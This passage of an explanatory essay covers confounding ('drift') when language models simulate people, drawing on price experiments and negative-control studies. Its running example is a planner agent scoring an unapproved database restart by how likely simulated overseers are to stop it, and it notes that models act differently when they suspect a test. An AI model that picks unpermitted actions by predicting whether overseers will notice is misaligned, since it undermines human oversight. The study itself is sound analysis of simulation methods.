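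true effect = [μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)] − ½[μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] − ½[μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the simulated effect. The other two hold the action fixed and change only the people.

In the maintenance example, suppose the response is to stop the agent. Suppose also that the model simulates attentive overseers 60% of the time when the text describes a report, but only 15% of the time when it describes a restart. Attentive overseers stop the agent after a restart, and nobody stops it after a report. The simulated stop rate is therefore 0 for a report and 0.15 for a restart. This gives the restart a value of 9.8 − 3 = 6.8, and the planner restarts the database.

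The second bracket is 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45 and the third is 0, so the corrected effect is 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375. The restart is then worth 2.3, and the planner files the report. The restart's true value is still lower, at −2.2, because the formula averages over the two imagined groups, and only 37.5% of those people are attentive. Removing drift ensures that both actions are evaluated on the same people, but those people may differ from the ones the planner will meet.

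Drift can also make the planner too cautious. If stories about unapproved restarts usually end with somebody noticing, the model will simulate overseers who are more attentive than real ones.

### The price experiment

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) found this problem in a simulated shop. They chose 40 grocery products and varied each one's price from zero to twice its regular price, in 11 steps. At each price, they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times, in the role of a customer, whether it would buy the product. They also asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, who each saw every product at one random price.

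Real people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less when the product was cheap, even after the researchers excluded the price of zero.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in facts that the prompt had left blank. When they raised the product's price, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. At a low price, the product therefore had a cheaper rival and an earlier expiry date, both of which would make it less tempting.

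The last price paid is the clearest evidence of drift, since today's price can't change it. The competing price is more ambiguous, because a real shopper who hasn't looked at the other brand might reasonably guess that it is expensive too, and that guess would be part of the shopper's reaction.

Giving the simulated customers ages, incomes and other demographic details brought the demand curve closer to the human one. But when Gui and Toubia also stated a rival's price, the customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers don't all check the other price. Gui and Toubia use the term "focalism" for giving a detail too much weight because the prompt mentions it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which simulated shoppers almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies.

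A further test added personal traits in stages and measured the mean absolute error of the predictions.

| What the prompt says about the customer | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 14 social and demographic details | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how freely the customer spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 details, now including patience and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details, now including financial literacy and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
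| 30 details, now including personality scores | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait to the description more than halved the prediction error, but most traits added after it made the predictions worse. A longer description of an overseer is therefore not necessarily better.

### Telling the model how the price was set

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The price is $5" may mean that somebody set the price to $5 or that the price happened to be $5. If one prompt stands for two questions with different right answers, no model can answer both correctly.

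If a planner uses a language model only to predict the effects of interventions, engineers could avoid this problem by training the model to interpret every prompt as describing an intervention. Gui and Toubia doubt that the training would carry over to new questions. A model trained on experiments that randomised the price of Coca-Cola might still treat that price as random when asked about a change in the price of Pepsi.

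The researchers' preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. In the version they tried, the model predicts the overall results of an experiment with randomly assigned prices. This worked better than the other remedies they tested but still didn't match the human results. The predictions also changed when they split the price range between two experiments, although newer models were more consistent.

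Describing the experiment to the simulated person can create the same error as treating an overseer as if they had been told about it. Some shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality. A shopper who knew the price was random would have no reason to, so telling the simulated shopper would remove a real part of the reaction along with the drift. Likewise, an overseer who was told that an experimenter had assigned the restart would not become suspicious.

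A prompt can describe the experiment to the model without revealing it to the simulated person. When the model forecasts overall results, it doesn't have to take the role of a shopper. Gui and Toubia also propose, but don't test, a prompt that describes the whole experiment and simulates one price at a time. A planner could adapt this prompt so that the model has the design but the simulated overseer does not. The prompt would explain that someone imposed the restart for comparison, that the restart is not evidence about the overseer's character, and that the overseer sees only an unexplained restart.

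This works only if the model can keep what it knows out of the character's reasoning. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a failure to do so could matter. It repeats Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about the length of some lines. About a third of real participants go along with them. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine group task, but when the prompt named the Asch experiment, it gave the group's wrong answer in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the right one. Two Llama models hardly changed their answers between the two prompts.

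Neither version of the prompt produced a human rate of conformity in any of the three models. Bose cautions that the experiment's name may have worked as an instruction, so the result doesn't prove that the model was acting out a role it recognised. Bose also told the subject directly, which is a harsher test than telling only the forecaster. Still, the result shows that one sentence about the design can matter more than everything else in the scene.

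### Measuring drift with negative controls

The planner can ask a simulated person about traits that the model has assigned without stating them. Lin and colleagues borrow a tool from epidemiology called a negative control, a question whose answer the intervention can't affect. For example, reading an argument about immigration doesn't change anyone's race, so if simulated people report a different mix of races after reading one argument than after another, the model has simulated a different population for each argument.

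A useful control must also depend on the hidden traits that might drift. Lin and colleagues measure drift as the total variation distance between the answers under the two versions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. If 70% of answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes" in one version and 50% in the other, the distance is 0.2.

They ran three experiments in which each persona started with only an age and a sex, taken from real respondents.

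| Experiment | What differs between the two versions | Main question | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A statement that border security should be a high or a low priority | How much of a priority is reducing illegal immigration? | Citizenship, race, party, ideology and views on five other policies |
| Books | An AI recommender speaks well or badly of one of five books | How likely are you to read it? | Citizenship, race, party, ideology and whether the person had heard of the book |
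| Films | The same, with one of five films | How likely are you to watch it? | The same, for the film |

For most models, the experiments used 100 personas with 30 trials each, and put every question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. The models were two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini runs used only 10 personas with five trials each because of the computation they required.

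Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across models and experiments. The measure needs a baseline, though, because small samples differ by chance. If a simulated person answers a yes-or-no question at random, the average distance between two sets of 30 answers will be about 0.10 even without drift, and between two sets of five it will be about 0.25. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which makes the Gemini results the hardest to interpret.

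Some of the controls are also imperfect. An argument about national security might lead a real person to rate terrorism as a higher priority, which would be a reaction rather than drift. Questions about race or citizenship avoid this problem, but some models' answers to them barely changed in the book experiment, even when the main result was still changing.

GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two smallest and oldest models, drifted very little in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at inferring a coherent person from scattered clues, so a more capable model would drift more. In a separate test with the books, the same two models were the worst at recalling details of their personas after the conversation, which fits that explanation.

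Other results fit it less well. Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey. In some settings, GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer the control questions, and a model that refuses in both versions will appear not to drift. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a planner shouldn't assume that a better model will remove the problem.

### Adding personal details

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues fix more of the person's traits in advance:

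1. They run both versions and compare the answers to the control questions.
2. If the answers differ too much, they ask the simulated person for two more personal details, under each version.
3. They pick one set of answers at random from the two versions and add it to the persona for both.
4. They start the conversation again with the longer description and repeat the check.

The first details were generic, such as region, income, education and marital status. Religion came next, followed by 20 questions about the topic itself, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

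In the survey, the full procedure reduced drift. But the generic demographics initially increased drift for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, much as adjusting for only some confounders can increase bias in ordinary statistics. Drift then fell as the researchers added religion and the targeted questions. In the book and film experiments, drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B in both, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. It hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

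The measured effects of the statements and recommendations also shifted over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. But Lin and colleagues didn't compare these effects with human results, which would be needed to show whether the final figures were more accurate. They may not be, since Gui and Toubia's table shows that predictions can get worse as a persona gets longer.

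### Checking a simulated overseer

The methods in these two papers suggest a check a planner could run. The planner would simulate the overseer in two separate branches, one after a report and one after a restart, and ask both copies the same questions. Neither research team studied an overseer watching an agent, so this application is an inference from their work and remains untested.

The difficulty is keeping the overseer's past fixed while letting their current suspicion change, since that suspicion is the reaction the planner is trying to predict.

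| Question | Answer after a report | Answer after a restart | What a different pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long have you supervised this agent? | Same | Same | Drift in the overseer's history |
| Before today, how likely did you think a malfunction was? | 0.02 | 0.02 | Drift in prior trust |
| How often do sound agents restart databases? | 1% | 1% | Drift in the overseer's model of the agent |
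| What did the agent just do? | Filed a report | Restarted the database | Overseer treated as blind |
| How likely is a malfunction now? | 0.010 | 0.505 | With the other answers correct, a faulty update or an overseer treated as told |

The second question matters most in this example. Suppose the model simulates a more trusting overseer when its input mentions a restart, with a prior of 0.004 instead of 0.02 that the agent is malfunctioning. A restart is still fifty times as likely from a malfunctioning agent as from a working one, and this overseer updates correctly to 0.167. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so the overseer doesn't stop the agent, and the planner scores the restart at 9.8.

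After a restart, the overseer from the first conversation would have reached a suspicion of 0.505 instead of 0.167, and the difference is drift. This is hard to see from the final beliefs alone, because a rise from 0.010 after a report to 0.167 after a restart seems sensible. In this example, a prior below about 0.5% would prevent the stop.

Real people may misremember how much they trusted an agent once it has done something alarming, so a changed answer about prior trust isn't always drift. The planner can avoid this problem by asking about trust before the action appears in the text, when the answer can't depend on the action. It would then copy the answer into both conversations, as a twin network shares whatever the action can't affect. Lin and colleagues collect their details from both versions after the intervention, but collecting them beforehand seems better for a planner. Traits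 that nobody asked about could still drift.

The questions can also bias the answers. A simulated overseer whose description mentions the 2% chance of a malfunction may think about malfunctions more than a real one would, just as the simulated shoppers focused on the competing price. The planner could check for this by comparing the stop rates with and without that detail.

The planner should also separate what the overseer believes from what is true in the scene. A language model that reads about a restart may infer that the database was already failing. The overseer may suspect an emergency, and the planner should predict that suspicion, but the restart can't have caused an earlier fault. The planner can ask the model, as narrator, whether the database was healthy an hour before the action. The answer should be the same in both versions of the scene, even if the overseer's guess changes.

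Finally, the planner needs to control for how it words the action. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that replacing even one word in a prompt changes more than the attribute the researcher meant to change. For example, "restarted the database without permission" implies that the agent did something wrong, while "ran a database restart" doesn't. The planner could describe the same restart in several ways and run each version several times. If the simulated responses to two descriptions of the same restart differ as much as the responses to a report and a restart, the difference between the report and the restart means little.

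### Whether simulated people notice the set-up

A simulated overseer may work out that the scene is artificial without being told. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 studies that used language models to simulate societies. It gave six frontier models the instructions from these studies and asked what each simulation was meant to test. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of those involving strategic games and social dilemmas. Earlier models averaged 50.8% in a pilot, but it covered only 39 papers, so the different sample may explain part of the rise.

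Asking these models to guess the purpose doesn't show that they think about it while playing a role. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) also tested whether models identify a coordination game from its prompt. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) objects that a model can recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, without adding anything from its training data.

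*Trilemma* (2026) sorts remarks that AI agents made, unprompted, about whether the scenarios they were working through were real, such as "This is a constructed simulation." Some agents noticed that the clock advanced only when they used a tool. Others attributed a particular oddity to whoever built the scenario, for instance by suggesting that a timestamp was fake.

It would be a serious problem if a simulated overseer blamed the restart on the scenario's author, because the overseer would then have no reason to suspect the agent. The simulation would again be treating the overseer as if it had been told about an intervention, although the prompt doesn't mention one. The risk is probably greatest for the unusual actions that a planner most needs to ask about, since a routine report gives the overseer no reason to look for an author.

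A simulated overseer who suspects a safety test might instead stop the agent because stopping looks like the right answer. Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models refused more requests when they believed someone was auditing them and complied more when they believed a situation was hypothetical. Checking the model's reasoning for remarks about the scenario would catch this only when the model writes its suspicion down.

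### The size of the reaction

A simulated person who stays consistent and doesn't notice that the scene is artificial may still react too strongly or too weakly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared simulated and human responses in an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. The raw simulation recovered only 39% of the human effect. Adjusting the simulated responses to human data eliminated the difference.

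If a planner's simulation were equally muted, a restart would raise the stop rate by 0.234 instead of 0.6. The planner would score the restart at 5.1 and still file the report, but by a margin of 0.9 instead of the true 8.2. It would choose the restart if the restart were slightly more valuable.

Kutzner and colleagues note that simulated populations also tend to vary too little, with too few people at the extremes. The stop rate depends on how many overseers are suspicious enough to stop the agent, so a simulation could get their average suspicion right and still wrongly predict that all of them, or none of them, would stop it.

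Human data can correct these errors only if it includes people's reactions to the action in question. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on pilot data from two vaccination trials. Their predicted effects tended to copy differences already in the pilot, and the paper concludes that such models can't supply the size of a treatment's effect. For the maintenance agent, thousands of responses from overseers to reports would help a model imitate how overseers write and what they usually do. Those responses wouldn't show how many overseers would stop the agent after a restart, and the records contain fewer than 200 restarts in 10,000 occasions.
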